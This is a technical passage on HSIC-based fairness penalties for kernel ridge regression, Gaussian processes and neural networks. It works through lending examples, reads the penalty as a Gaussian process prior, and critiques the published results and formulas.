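The main practical limit is the size of the dataset. $K$ has an entry for every pair of people, so it takes about 36 gigabytes for 66,666 records, and the time to solve the equations grows with the cube of the number of records. In 2017 Pérez-Suay and colleagues trained on 5,000 of the 32,561 available Adult records. A developer might accept this limit because few kernel methods are as flexible. *Extending Fair Null-Space Projections for Continuous Attributes to Kernel Methods* (2025) points out that fair versions of support vector machines, another family of kernel models, need intricate changes to handle regression or continuous attributes.

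### What happens to the coefficients of a linear model

In a linear model with one input and no constant term, the penalty acts as extra ridge. If $c$ is the covariance between the input and the attribute, the best weight is

$$w=\frac{\sum_i x_iy_i}{\sum_i x_i^2+\lambda+\eta n c^2}.$$

If the first person in the earlier data, (1, 2), has $s=0$ and the second, (2, 4), has $s=1$, the covariance between the input and the attribute is 0.25. With $\lambda=0$ and $\eta=36$, the weight falls from 2 to 1.05, about as far as it fell with a ridge penalty of 5. An input uncorrelated with the attribute would keep its full weight.

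Several inputs can offset one another, so the result is less predictable. Suppose the inputs are standardised and uncorrelated with each other, and the ridge term is negligible. If $b_j$ is the coefficient of input $j$ without a penalty and $c_j$ is its covariance with the attribute, the penalised coefficient is

$$w_j=b_j-\frac{\eta\sum_k c_kb_k}{1+\eta\sum_k c_k^2}\,c_j.$$

The penalty shifts each coefficient in proportion to its input's covariance with the attribute. Suppose a lender's model uses income, with a covariance of 0.4 and a coefficient of 0.3, and savings, with a covariance of 0.1 and a coefficient of 0.6. At $\eta=36$ the coefficients become −0.06 and 0.51. The covariance between the score and the attribute falls from 0.18 to 0.025, but if two applicants have the same savings, the one with the higher income now gets a slightly lower score. The model is using income to cancel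 the dependence from savings. Applicants and regulators may find that hard to accept, so a developer should check the signs of the coefficients as well as the HSIC value.

### How much of the gap remains

The penalty never closes the group gap completely at a finite $\eta$, but the remaining share is easy to calculate. Suppose the inputs determine a 0/1 attribute and the ridge term is negligible, so the model can move each group's average freely. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026) usefully separates the overall average prediction from the difference between groups. Its fairness constraint acts only on the difference, so the average can stay where it was. The paper caps the difference instead of penalising it, but the separation also works with a penalty.

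Let the groups have shares $p$ and $q$, and let the gap be $g_0$ without a penalty and $g$ with one. Keeping the overall average fixed, the model has to move one group's predictions by $q(g_0-g)$ and the other's by $p(g_0-g)$ in the opposite direction. This adds $pq(g_0-g)^2$ to the mean squared error. The penalty is $\eta(pqg)^2$, and the sum of the two is smallest at

$$g=\frac{g_0}{1+\eta pq}.$$

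With $\eta=36$, 10% of the gap remains if the groups are equal in size, and 37% remains if one group makes up 5% of the population. Suppose a model predicts average repayment rates of 80% for group A and 60% for group B. With the penalty, the averages become 71% and 69% if the groups are equal in size, and 79.4% and 72.0% if B makes up 5% of the population.

The result also depends on how the developer codes the attribute. As *FairSplit* (2026) sets out, HSIC with linear kernels and one indicator per group is the sum of squared covariances over all groups. Coding two groups with two columns therefore doubles the penalty compared with a single 0/1 column. Normalising on the attribute's side has a larger effect, because the penalty becomes $\eta pqg^2$ and the remaining share is $1/(1+\eta)$ for any group sizes. A normalised penalty gives a rare group's gap less weight, but the accuracy lost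 by closing that gap is also smaller, in the same proportion.

| Penalty at η = 36 | Gap left, equal groups | Gap left, one group 5% |
|---|---|---|
| One 0/1 column | 10% | 37% |
| Two indicator columns | 5% | 23% |
| Normalised on the attribute's side | 3% | 3% |

A value of $\eta$ is therefore hard to interpret without the coding and the group sizes. The units of a continuous attribute also matter, since recording age in months instead of years makes the penalty 144 times as strong at the same $\eta$. Changing the units of the outcome makes no difference, because it scales the squared error and the penalty equally.

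Real inputs rarely determine the attribute exactly. For an attribute in a single column, the closed-form solution gives a more general result for the training data:

$$\text{remaining share}=\frac{1}{1+\eta v},\qquad v=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)\,\hat s_i.$$

Here $\hat s_i$ is the prediction from the same kernel ridge regression, fitted without the penalty to the centred attribute $s-\bar s$. If the inputs determine the attribute and the ridge term is negligible, $v=pq$. If the inputs explain only half of the attribute's variance, $v$ is half as large, and for groups of equal size $\eta=36$ leaves 18% of the gap instead of 10%. Closing a gap of a given size also reduces accuracy by twice as much, because the model has to adjust its predictions using only an imprecise estimate of the attribute.

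The algebra also shows what the penalised model is. Its predictions are

$$f_\eta(x)=f_0(x)-\eta\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(f_0,s)}{1+\eta v}\,\hat s(x),$$

which is the ordinary model minus a multiple of a model that predicts the attribute. For a single attribute column, a developer can fit those two models once and get the results for every value of $\eta$ by arithmetic.

### Tracing the curve and choosing a point

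The developer next fits the model over a grid of values of $\eta$ and plots validation error against dependence. In their experiments on real data, Pérez-Suay and colleagues first chose the ridge parameter and the input kernel's width to minimise validation error without a penalty. They then chose the attribute kernel's width to maximise the measured dependence, a sensible precaution against a width that hides dependence, and tried 25 values of $\mu$ between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{3}$. On the Adult data, the kernel model produced predictions that were nearly independent of sex, with a low classification error. On a survey of contraceptive use among 1,473 married women in Indonesia, the method could reach any level of dependence with an increase of 2–5% in classification error.

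Deriving a grid from the remaining-gap formula is safer than copying that one. As printed, a $\mu$ of 1,000 with 5,000 training records is an $\eta$ of only 0.2, which would leave over 90% of the gap between any two groups. The curves for the Adult data show much larger reductions, so the code presumably scaled the penalty differently. With a single 0/1 column, covering remaining shares from 90% down to 1% takes a grid of $\eta$ from 0.4 to about 400 for equal groups, and from 2.3 to about 2,100 if one group makes up 5% of the records.

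Researchers have suggested several ways to choose a point on the curve. Lee and colleagues use validation data to look for the "elbow", where further reductions in dependence start to reduce accuracy much more. This method is hard to apply to mean parity with two groups, where Wei and colleagues proved that the relation is quadratic. Closing the first 90% of the gap causes 81% of the accuracy loss at full parity, and closing the last 10% causes the other 19%. A parabola has no natural elbow, so where one appears depends mostly on how the axes are scaled.

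*Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease* (2025) instead combines rescaled measures of accuracy and fairness into one score, with a weight the user specifies. It gives each group its own penalty weight, draws candidate sets of weights at random and picks the set with the best score in five-fold cross-validation. With one common $\eta$ and more than two groups, small groups tend to keep a larger share of their gap, and separate weights let a developer strengthen the penalty for them. Wei and colleagues avoid the problem by shrinking every group's gap by the same fraction, which is probably easier to explain to the people affected.

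With a combined score, the policy decision still depends on a weight that few people outside the project could interpret. A cap on the gap between groups is easier to defend. In their 2026 study of mean parity, Petrulionyte and colleagues set several limits on dependence, used validation data to choose the most accurate model within each limit, and only then looked at the test results. A lender could do the same by limiting the gap in predicted repayment to, say, two percentage points.

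Small validation sets make any of these rules unreliable. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) traced curves for four data sets, and the most erratic was for German Credit, which has only 1,000 records. With 50 people in the smaller group, the standard error of that group's average can easily exceed a two-point limit. The developer can repeat the random split many times, as Pérez-Suay and colleagues did with 25 repetitions, to see how much the chosen $\eta$ varies, but this doesn't make up for having too few people in the data.

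### A test against a known, unbiased answer

Li and colleagues added the bias to their synthetic example themselves, so they could check something nobody can check on real data, which is whether a penalised model's predictions are closer to the true values or only further from the recorded ones. They compared a standard model, a penalised model, a model without the attribute, and a model trained on inputs from which they had removed the attribute's influence.

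For the Gaussian process fit at $\eta=200$, the correlation between predictions and attribute fell from 0.386 to 0.014, and the fit to the unbiased function rose from 0.356 to 0.530. The penalised model was therefore closer to the true quantity, though still far from it. Deleting the attribute left much of the bias in place, and cleaning the inputs also failed. However, the penalised model's improvement depends on the disputed premise that the true quantity is independent of the attribute.

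The comparison is also of little use to the many lenders whose models do not receive an applicant's race at prediction time. The penalised model still receives the attribute as an input, and in this example it needs the attribute to predict the sign of the true quantity. The other model has neither the attribute nor the penalty, so the comparison does not isolate the penalty's effect. These lenders would need a comparison between two models without the attribute as an input, one trained with the penalty and one without.

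Pérez-Suay and colleagues found that the benefit of keeping the protected attribute as an input depended on the model. On the Adult data, removing it made almost no difference to the linear model but worsened the trade-off for the kernel model. Removing it also worsened the results on the contraceptive data. A lender that cannot use the attribute for prediction should therefore expect a worse trade-off than in the headline results, particularly if it uses a flexible model.

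### A 2026 comparison with newer methods

Petrulionyte and colleagues removed the attribute from the inputs of every method, so their study is closer to this situation. They measured disparity as the variance of the average prediction across values of the attribute, which is zero under mean parity. Their linear HSIC baseline also used a linear prediction model.

In their simulation with the wavy curve, a three-dimensional attribute determines a hidden variable $W$, drawn from a standard normal distribution. The inputs and the outcome are

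$$X_1=q(W)+\text{noise},\qquad Y=q(W)+2X_2+\text{noise},\qquad q(W)\propto\sin(2W)-2e^{-2}W.$$

The second term of $q$ removes its linear correlation with $W$. If the penalty is the disparity itself, with weight $\alpha$, the best weight on $X_1$ is $1/(1.0225+\alpha)$, which falls from 0.98 without a penalty to about 0.5 at $\alpha=1$. The best weight on $X_2$, whose average does not vary with the attribute, stays at 2 for every $\alpha$.

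The linear HSIC penalty cannot produce this path. Its population value is zero for every choice of the two weights, so a larger $\eta$ only penalises chance correlations in the sample more heavily. Petrulionyte and colleagues trained every method at 17 penalty values on ten random draws of the data. FBO stayed closest to the best possible curve among the versions of their own regression-based method.

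They left out a Gaussian kernel on the attribute because of the computation it requires, but that was not an obstacle here, since the HSIC model trained on 4,000 records and would have needed only 16 million similarities. Without that kernel, the test does not show how the original 2017 kernel version would have performed.

The second comparison used 21 data sets, selected from 105 public regression tasks. Petrulionyte and colleagues treated between 3 and 20 continuous columns in each as the protected attribute. They chose columns that were related to the outcome and had proxies among the remaining inputs, and kept only tasks where removing the dependence would noticeably reduce accuracy. The columns were not necessarily sensitive in the ordinary sense. A method won a round if it had the lowest test error among those that met a limit on disparity. ITD, a variant of FBO that also tracks how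 the regression on the attribute changes during training, had the highest average win rate at all three limits. FBO came second at the strictest and loosest limits.

This is weak evidence about the HSIC penalty itself. The other methods used neural networks with two hidden layers, so a linear model could be less accurate even with an equally good penalty. The HSIC penalty may also have been too weak. Petrulionyte and colleagues reused the published grid, with training sets of at least 3,333 records. If their code followed the printed formula, $\eta$ never exceeded 0.3, which leaves at least 77% of the covariance between the predictions and a single standardised attribute. However, the two new methods were also at a disadvantage, because they fitted their predictions with only half as many labelled outcomes.

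On the crime data, linear HSIC performed about as well as FBO and ITD at most levels of disparity. The models predicted the rate of reported violent crime from 72 inputs, and the ten protected measures covered race, age, birthplace and English proficiency. The full HSIC search took a median of 0.58 seconds, compared with 9.4 for FBO and 47 for ITD.

The most likely explanation is that average predictions in these data change roughly linearly with the demographic percentages, so linear covariance captures most of the disparity. Another result from the same experiment supports this. A different penalty that also detects only linear relations reached the lowest disparity of any method, as measured by a flexible regression, though it reduced accuracy much more. The data set is also small, with 1,200 training records, so a linear model is at less of a disadvantage to a neural network, and the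 same grid reaches a stronger penalty, with $\eta$ up to 0.83. The ranking is still tentative because all five runs drew on the same 1,994 communities.

A developer who chooses linear HSIC for its speed can check whether it misses a curved effect of the attribute. Petrulionyte and colleagues fit a flexible model that predicts the scores from the attribute on one half of the evaluation data, measure the variation in its predictions on the other half, then swap the halves and average the results. If the average variation is sizeable while linear HSIC is close to zero, the developer needs a richer kernel on the attribute, and increasing $\eta$ will not help.

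## Reading the penalty as a Gaussian process prior

Li and colleagues introduced the Gaussian process interpretation of the HSIC penalty, which follows from the penalised objective in a few lines of algebra. The derivation also shows what we assume about the group gap, before observing any outcomes, when we choose a given penalty weight.

### From the penalty to a new covariance

Let $f$ now stand for the list of predictions on the training records. If $K$ is invertible, the squared size of the function is $f^\top K^{-1}f$. Multiplying the penalised objective by $n$ and dividing it by $\lambda$ gives

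$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\lVert y-f\rVert^2+f^\top K^{-1}f+\delta\,f^\top HLH f,\qquad \delta=\frac{\eta}{\lambda n}.$$

To turn a cost into a probability, multiply it by $-\tfrac12$ and take the exponential. The squared errors become the likelihood, in which each outcome equals the function's value plus normal noise with variance $\lambda$. The ridge term becomes the ordinary prior, with covariance $K$. The penalty is also quadratic in $f$, so it merges with that prior:

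$$e^{-\frac12 f^\top K^{-1}f}\;e^{-\frac{\delta}{2} f^\top HLHf}=e^{-\frac12 f^\top(K^{-1}+\delta HLH)f}.$$

This is a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance

$$\tilde K=(K^{-1}+\delta HLH)^{-1}.$$

The likelihood has not changed, so minimising the penalised cost is the same as finding the most probable function under the new prior.

Take two people in different groups whose values have prior variances of 1 and 3 and no correlation. With a single 0/1 column for the attribute and $\delta=4$,

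$$\tilde K=\left[\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&\tfrac13\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}\right]^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.6\\0.6&1.2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The two values now have a correlation of about 0.6, and the variance of the difference between them has fallen from 4 to 0.8.

### New applicants and the order of the factors

The covariance above covers only the training records. Sindhwani, Niyogi and Belkin (2005), in *Beyond the Point Cloud*, had already derived the formula for new points in order to make classifiers follow the shape of unlabelled data. If two classes lie on concentric circles and only one point on each circle is labelled, a standard Gaussian kernel separates the classes with a straight line. Adding a penalty on functions that change along a circle curves the boundary so that it separates the two circles.

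Their result holds for any charge of the form $f^\top Mf$ that is never negative. They show that the new kernel differs from the old one only by a weighted sum of kernels centred on the data points, then solve a set of linear equations for the weights. With $M=\delta HLH$, their formula becomes

$$\tilde k(x,z)=k(x,z)-k_x^\top\big(HLHK+\delta^{-1}I\big)^{-1}HLH\,k_z,$$

where $k_x$ lists the similarity of $x$ to each training record.

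The 2019 preprint by Li and colleagues prints $KHLH$ inside the inverse instead of $HLHK$. In the two-person example, the printed order gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.4&1.8\\-0.6&4.8\end{pmatrix},$$

which cannot be a covariance matrix, because the covariance of the first value with the second differs from that of the second with the first. The proof in the preprint also inverts $HLH$, which never has an inverse, because centring removes any constant. The result itself survives, since the derivation by Sindhwani and colleagues does not need that inverse.

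A developer working from the preprint or the 2022 journal version can test the code by checking that the new kernel is symmetric and that it equals $(K^{-1}+\delta HLH)^{-1}$ on the training records. The test needs at least three records, because with two records and a Gaussian kernel both orders give the same answer.

### A made-up observation of no gap

There is a more intuitive way to read the same formula. With a single 0/1 column, define

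$$T=\sum_i(s_i-\bar s)\,f(x_i)=npq\times\text{group gap}.$$

The penalty's factor in the prior is then $e^{-\delta T^2/2}$, which is proportional to the likelihood of getting zero when measuring $T$ with normal noise of variance $1/\delta$. The modified prior is therefore the ordinary prior conditioned on a made-up measurement showing no gap. A richer attribute kernel adds one such measurement for each direction in which the attribute can vary.

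Chu, Sindhwani and colleagues, in *Relational Learning with Gaussian Processes*, derived a covariance of the same form from real observations. They treated hyperlinks between web pages as evidence that the pages belonged to the same category, updated a Gaussian process on the links, and used the result as the prior for learning from labels. Their update changed the correlations between pages but left every mean at zero, as the fairness penalty does. The fairness penalty, however, treats the absence of a gap as if it had been observed, although nobody has measured it.

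Suppose there are 100 people in two equal groups and the prior variance of the group gap is 1. Then $T$ is 25 times the gap. With $\delta=0.0016$, the noise variance is 625 for $T$, or $625/25^2=1$ for the gap. This equals the gap's prior variance, so the penalty halves the prior variance to 0.5. If one group made up only 5% of the 100 people, the same $\delta$ would reduce the prior variance only from 1 to 0.97.

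Halving the prior variance hardly changes the fit. If everyone in a group gets the same prediction and the noise variance $\lambda$ is 1, the 100 recorded outcomes measure the gap with a variance of 0.04, which makes them 25 times as informative as the made-up measurement.

| δ | η | Prior variance of the gap | Share of the recorded gap that remains | Standard deviation after fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
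| 0 | 0 | 1 | 96% | 0.20 |
| 0.0016 | 0.16 | 0.5 | 93% | 0.19 |
| 0.36 | 36 | 0.004 | 10% | 0.06 |

The penalty acts like a made-up measurement of zero gap between the groups. This measurement is $\eta pq$ times as informative as the training outcomes, so a share $1/(1+\eta pq)$ of the gap remains when the ridge term is negligible. Removing 90% of the gap therefore requires $\eta pq = 9$, as if the developer had added nine fictional people with no gap for every real person.

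This seems to be the most useful way to explain a penalty weight to someone outside the project, because most people can form a view on adding 900 fictional people to 100 real ones, while few can judge whether $\eta=36$ is reasonable.

### Choosing settings by marginal likelihood

The marginal likelihood is the probability density that a prior gives to the recorded outcomes, averaged over all the functions the prior allows. For the modified prior,

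$$\log p(y)=-\tfrac12 y^\top(\tilde K+\lambda I)^{-1}y-\tfrac12\log\det(\tilde K+\lambda I)+\text{constant}.$$

The first term rewards settings that fit the outcomes, and the second penalises settings so flexible that they could have fitted almost any outcomes. A developer can adjust many settings at once by following the gradient of this expression, whereas a grid search over ten settings would be impractical. This approach also leaves all the labelled records available for training. Sindhwani, Chu and Keerthi found in *Semi-supervised Gaussian Process Classifiers* that this kind of selection clearly outperformed cross-validation when few labelled examples were available. Their prior also depended on the data, but they had no reason to think the labels were biased.

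Biased labels are a serious problem for this method if it is also used to choose $\delta$, which Li and colleagues treat as a parameter of the kernel. The method then gives a strong penalty only when there is hardly any recorded gap to remove. In the example with 100 people, if the recorded gap is 1, the marginal likelihood is highest at a $\delta$ of about 0.00007, which is practically no penalty. At $\delta=0.36$ the recorded gap is about 10,000 times less probable. For a recorded gap of 0.5, the maximum is at $\delta=0.006$, which leaves 84% of the gap in place. The marginal likelihood keeps rising as $\delta$ grows without limit only if the recorded gap is 0.2 or less, which is no more than one standard error.

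Chu and colleagues chose their settings with a joint criterion, which multiplies the probability of the labels by the probability of the links. The fairness equivalent would count the made-up measurement as evidence. In the example with a recorded gap of 1, this would raise the preferred $\delta$ to about 0.0018, which still leaves 92% of the gap. The criterion is also hard to justify here, because the developer would be using a made-up measurement to decide how much to trust that same measurement.

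The sensible approach is to choose $\eta$ as a matter of policy and use the marginal likelihood for the remaining settings. The developer should fix $\eta$ rather than $\delta$ because $\eta=\delta\lambda n$ depends on the noise estimate. If an optimiser halves that estimate while $\delta$ stays at 0.36, $\eta$ also halves, and the share of the gap that remains rises from 10% to 18%. The attribute kernel's width should stay fixed for a similar reason, unless the penalty is normalised.

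Li and colleagues ran experiments with both kernel ridge regression and the Gaussian process. The two give identical predictions when they use the same kernel, $\lambda$ and $\eta$, so any difference in accuracy or fairness between them comes from how their settings were chosen. It is not evidence that the prior itself makes a model fairer.

### Relevance weights on the crime data

One use of the marginal likelihood is to estimate how much each input matters. The developer gives every input its own length-scale,

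$$k(x,x')=\exp\Big(-\sum_j\frac{(x_j-x_j')^2}{2\ell_j^2}\Big),$$

and fits all the length-scales together. If $\ell_j$ is large, the function changes slowly with input $j$, so the input has little relevance over its usual range. Statisticians call this automatic relevance determination.

Li and colleagues applied it to data on crime in US communities, with ten inputs, and compared the length-scales with and without the fairness penalty. With the penalty, their measure of unfairness fell by about 95%, from 0.050 to 0.0024, while prediction error rose by 22%, from 0.627 to 0.766. Eight of the ten length-scales rose and two fell.

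It is plausible that the penalty made the model rely less on eight inputs that carry information about the attribute and more on the other two, but the length-scales are weak evidence for this. They describe the original kernel $k$, while the model predicts with $\tilde k$, which subtracts a term that depends on the attribute. An input can also become more relevant because the model uses it to cancel dependence from other inputs, as happened with income and savings in the linear example. If most length-scales rise together, the function is simply smoother, which would also raise the error.

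The developer can find out how the model uses an input by changing that input in individual records and seeing how the prediction changes. The length-scales are still convenient for deciding which inputs to examine first.

### What the uncertainty estimates mean

For a lender, the standard deviation of a prediction is useful mainly because it is large for applicants unlike anyone in the training data, and the lender can send those cases to a person. The modified prior keeps this property but changes the estimates unevenly. With one attribute column, the prior variance at a new point $x$ is

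$$\tilde k(x,x)=k(x,x)-\frac{\delta\,u(x)^2}{1+\delta\,\mathrm{Var}(T)},\qquad u(x)=\sum_i(s_i-\bar s)\,k(x_i,x),$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(T)$ is the variance of $T$ under the ordinary prior. The quantity $u(x)$ is far from zero if the applicant's inputs resemble those of one group much more than the other's. The penalty therefore reduces the stated uncertainty most for people whose inputs reveal their group, although the model has learned nothing new about them. A lender that refers uncertain cases to a person should check whether the penalty changes who gets referred.

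The uncertainty about the gap is even easier to misread. In the bottom row of the table, a recorded gap of 1 leads to an estimate of 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.06, so a 95% interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.22. The interval is narrow because of the 900 fictional people, but a developer might present it as statistical evidence that the model is close to parity. The 100 real outcomes alone would give an estimate of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2.

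Part of the difficulty is that the likelihood assumes errors in the recorded outcomes are independent and average out to zero. If a lender's records systematically understate repayment in one group, those errors do not average out, and the prior has to outweigh outcomes that the model assumes are unbiased. A more accurate model of biased records would add a separate group offset to the noise. We could not distinguish that offset from a real gap in repayment using the data alone, so we would need outside evidence about the records, as we did when choosing between full and conditional parity.

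### A prior that grows with the sample

A prior normally describes what someone believes before seeing the data, so collecting more data does not strengthen it. The modified prior does get stronger, because at a fixed $\eta$ the precision of the made-up measurement of the gap is $\eta n(pq)^2/\lambda$, which grows in proportion to the sample size $n$. With 10,000 people instead of 100, $\eta=36$ corresponds to 90,000 fictional people instead of 900. The remaining share of the gap therefore stays at 10% however much data the developer collects.

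If the developer treats the prior as a real belief and keeps the made-up measurement unchanged, that measurement matters less as real records are added. With 900 fictional people and 10,000 real ones, about 92% of the recorded gap remains. Copying $\delta$ from the old model to the new one instead makes the penalty stronger as records are added, because the sum $T$ covers more people. At $\delta=0.36$ and 10,000 records, $\eta$ is 3,600 and only 0.1% of the gap remains. For any finite value, a large enough recorded gap still produces a large gap in the predictions. The modified prior is therefore more accurately described as a policy preference expressed as a probability distribution than as a belief.

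The prior also depends on who is in the sample, since $T$ sums predictions over the training records. If an applicant's inputs are unlike any training record, $u(x)$ is close to zero and the applicant's prediction gets the ordinary prior, which does not favour parity.

This dependence has one practical advantage. Computing $T$ requires inputs and attributes but no outcomes, and the formula from Sindhwani and colleagues works for labelled and unlabelled points alike. A lender does not know whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, but it can include them in the made-up measurement if it knows their attribute. The penalty then acts on the gap among all applicants instead of the gap among those who received loans, which is closer to what most people mean by a fair lending model. (Conversely, people with an unknown attribute can contribute outcomes without entering the measurement.)

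### Only averages, and only on the model's own scale

The derivation works because a linear kernel on predictions makes the penalty quadratic in $f$. With a Gaussian kernel on predictions, multiplying the ordinary prior by the penalty's exponential no longer gives a normal distribution, so the developer would lose the formula for $\tilde k$ and the exact marginal likelihood. The modified prior can therefore express at most mean parity.

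The simple penalty for equalised odds, which sums HSIC within each outcome, again yields a covariance. Perez-Suay and colleagues likewise expect a closed-form solution for their conditional penalty. But the matrix that replaces $HLH$ in the simple penalty depends on who repaid. The resulting distribution already uses the outcomes, so it is not a prior for them, and a marginal likelihood computed from it would use them twice.

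For yes-or-no outcomes, a Gaussian process classifier passes the function $f$ through a curve to get a probability. The modified prior can be used there, but it favours equal group averages of $f$, so the average probabilities can still differ. Suppose everyone in group A has $f=0$, while three people in group B have $f=-1$ and one has $f=3$. Both groups average 0, but with a cumulative normal curve the average probability is 0.50 in A and 0.37 in B. A developer who needs equal approval rates has to check the gap in the final decisions, or fit the 0/1 outcomes by squared error and accept some predictions below 0 or above 1.

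### Restricting the functions instead

As $\delta$ goes to infinity, the made-up measurement becomes noiseless and every function the prior allows has zero gap on the training records. Fitzsimons, Al Ali and colleagues (2018) imposed mean parity directly in this way in *A General Framework for Fair Regression*, and objected that a penalty gives no guarantee about the bias of the trained model. This objection is too strong for kernel ridge regression, where a formula gives the exact remaining gap on the training data, but it applies to models without such a formula.

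Their main application is decision trees, which predict the average outcome in each leaf, the final subset into which the tree sorts a record. Let $z_j$ be the share of group A in leaf $j$ minus the share of group B. Mean parity requires only a simple correction to each leaf's prediction $y_j$:

$$y_j-z_j\,\frac{\sum_i z_iy_i}{\sum_i z_i^2}.$$

The paper prints a plus sign, which would double the gap. Suppose three leaves contain 50%, 30% and 20% of group A, and 20%, 30% and 50% of group B, with predictions of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The gap between the groups' average predictions is 0.12. After the correction the predictions are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.7, and both groups average 0.73. People in the middle leaf, which contains 30% of each group, keep their score but move from second place to first. A lender can apply the correction to a tree it already uses, and needs the attribute only for the training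 records. The guarantee assumes that each group of future applicants is spread across the leaves as it was in the training records.

Tan, Fredrikson and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Fair Representations for Kernel Models*, also restrict the function space, but aim for full independence. They first estimate which functions of the inputs capture everything the inputs reveal about the attribute. The functions uncorrelated with those form a "fair subspace", and they build a Gaussian process whose samples all lie in it. A parameter $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1 controls the trade-off between fairness and predictive accuracy. At 1 the model stays inside the fair subspace, and at 0 it uses the functions that best predict the outcome.

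This design deals better with biased labels. Tan and colleagues also choose their covariance by maximising the marginal likelihood, but the user sets $\epsilon$ beforehand, and every covariance available to the optimiser produces functions in the permitted space. A large recorded gap can change which of those functions the model gives most weight, but the model stays within that space. With a penalty, fitting the labels always works against $\delta$.

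The claim of full independence rests on strong assumptions. The proof that the remaining features have zero covariance with the attribute requires the kernel-transformed inputs to follow an elliptical distribution, a family that includes the normal distribution. Moving from zero covariance to independence requires the features and the attribute to be jointly normal. Tan and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that most low-dimensional projections of high-dimensional data are nearly normal. That may be reasonable for the features, but a 0/1 attribute such as sex is never normal, so for such an attribute the argument establishes only equal averages, the same target as the modified prior. The fair subspace is also an estimate, and the bound on its error shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many records.

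They tested the method on five data sets. On the Adult census data and on Compas, a set of criminal risk scores, with gender as the protected attribute, it was generally more accurate than the alternatives at a given level of fairness, though another method got closer to equalised odds on Compas by giving up accuracy. On three regression tasks with two protected attributes each, it had lower error than the one competing method that could handle two. They measured fairness by the correlation between predictions and attribute, so the tests could not show whether the distributions matched beyond their averages. They did not compare the method with an HSIC penalty, so it is unclear whether restricting the functions loses less accuracy than penalising them.

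## Training neural networks and large pretrained models with the penalty

A neural network has no formula for its best fit, so the developer adjusts its weights in many small steps, each using a batch of records. The developer has to estimate the dependence from the same batch, which makes the penalty noisier than in kernel regression. But the method can handle far more data and allows a Gaussian kernel on the predictions.

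### Estimating dependence from a batch

At each step the developer calculates predictions for $B$ people, adds $\eta$ times their HSIC to the prediction error, and moves the network's weights in the direction that reduces the total fastest. With linear kernels and a 0/1 attribute, the derivative of HSIC with respect to person $i$'s prediction is

$$\frac{\partial\,\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}}}{\partial f_i}=\frac{2C}{B}\,(s_i-\bar s),$$

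where $C$ is the covariance between predictions and attribute in the batch. In the earlier four-person example, with predictions of 3, 5, 1 and 3, $C$ is 0.5. The derivative is 0.125 for the first two people and −0.125 for the other two, so the step pushes the higher-scoring group down and the other group up. Everyone in a group gets the same push, and it weakens as the gap closes. With a Gaussian kernel the push differs between individuals. It moves each prediction towards nearby predictions in the other group and away from nearby predictions in the same group.

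The penalty takes little computation, because a batch of 1,024 people needs only about a million similarities. In *FairSplit*, which reports the most recent large comparison, an HSIC penalty on the outputs raised training time on one graphics processor from 11.4 to 11.9 seconds on the Adult data and from 27.7 to 28.4 seconds on a set of face images.

Noise is a bigger problem, because the upward bias of the HSIC estimate is largest in small samples. For two equal groups and predictions with a standard deviation of 0.2, chance alone produces the same average penalty as a real gap of $0.4/\sqrt{B}$. Han, Chi and colleagues (2023), in *FFB*, a benchmark of fairness methods for neural networks, used batches of very different sizes:

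| Batch size | Data | Real gap with the same penalty as chance |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | COMPAS, German Credit | 7.1 points |
| 128 | Face images | 3.5 points |
| 1,024 | Adult | 1.3 points |
| 4,096 | Large census data sets | 0.6 points |

If one group makes up only 5% of the records, the figure for a batch of 128 rises to 8.1 points. A developer who wants a gap below two points therefore needs large batches or an unbiased estimator.

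Another option is to sample each batch so that the groups are equally represented. *Achieving Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Under Rényi Differential Privacy* (Hyrup, Panagiotou and colleagues, 2025) does this when training a model that generates synthetic records. Balanced batches stop the penalty from shrinking when one group is rare, but if the prediction error is calculated on the same half-minority batches, the predicted probabilities can be distorted. It seems better to calculate the error on an ordinary batch and the penalty on a separate balanced one. Balancing also adds no new data, so if a data set has only 50 members of the smaller group, a balanced batch of 128 has to repeat some of them.

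In preliminary experiments for *FairSplit*, fairness penalties worked better once the network had learned the task, so every penalised model first trained for 50 steps without one. Han and colleagues found that fairness measures fluctuated much more than accuracy during training on tabular and image data. Results were steadier when training stopped only after the step size had become very small. One run can still look fair by luck, so developers should train from several random starting points.

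### What remains of the prior

Formally, a penalty on a network's loss still multiplies a prior over its weights by $e^{-\text{penalty}}$, but the result is not a Gaussian process, and there is no formula for its covariance or marginal likelihood. The interpretation also assumes that the developer measures HSIC on all the training records and reaches the minimum of the loss plus the penalty, and batch training does neither. The formula for the remaining gap does not apply either, because classifiers normally use a different loss from squared error, so $\eta=36$ no longer corresponds to nine fictional people for every real one.

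Penalty weights are also hard to compare between networks. Han and colleagues tried HSIC weights from 50 to 1,000. For face images, *FairSplit* selected a weight of 50 and a kernel width of 5 for the output penalty. If that kernel acts on probabilities between 0 and 1, it is almost linear and about 25 times smaller than a linear kernel. The weight of 50 is then equivalent to about 2 with a linear kernel, and the penalty in effect targets mean parity.

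There is one useful exception. Many developers take a large pretrained network, leave its weights alone, and fit only a new output layer. If they use squared error and linear kernels, the exact solution returns. Let $Z$ hold the centred features the network produces for each person, and let $c$ list each feature's covariance with the attribute. The best weights for the output layer are

$$w=\big(Z^\top Z+\lambda I+\eta n\,cc^\top\big)^{-1}Z^\top y.$$

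The matrix has one row per feature instead of one per person, so a laptop can handle a million records with 256 features. The modified prior and the formula for the remaining gap also apply here, with the network's features as the inputs.

### Penalising the output or the embedding

Most networks first turn the inputs into a list of numbers, the embedding, and then calculate the prediction from it in an output layer. The penalty can be applied to the embedding or to the prediction. Suppose the embedding contains $z_1=u+s$ and $z_2=s$, where $s$ is the protected attribute and $u$ is independent of it. If the output is $z_1-z_2=u$, a penalty on the prediction is zero, but a penalty on the embedding would be large because the embedding still contains $s$.

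An embedding that is independent of the attribute gives a stronger result, because every prediction computed from it is independent too. It is also harder to achieve, because the output layer can no longer use one attribute-related feature to cancel another, and the penalty has to remove the attribute from hundreds of numbers instead of one.

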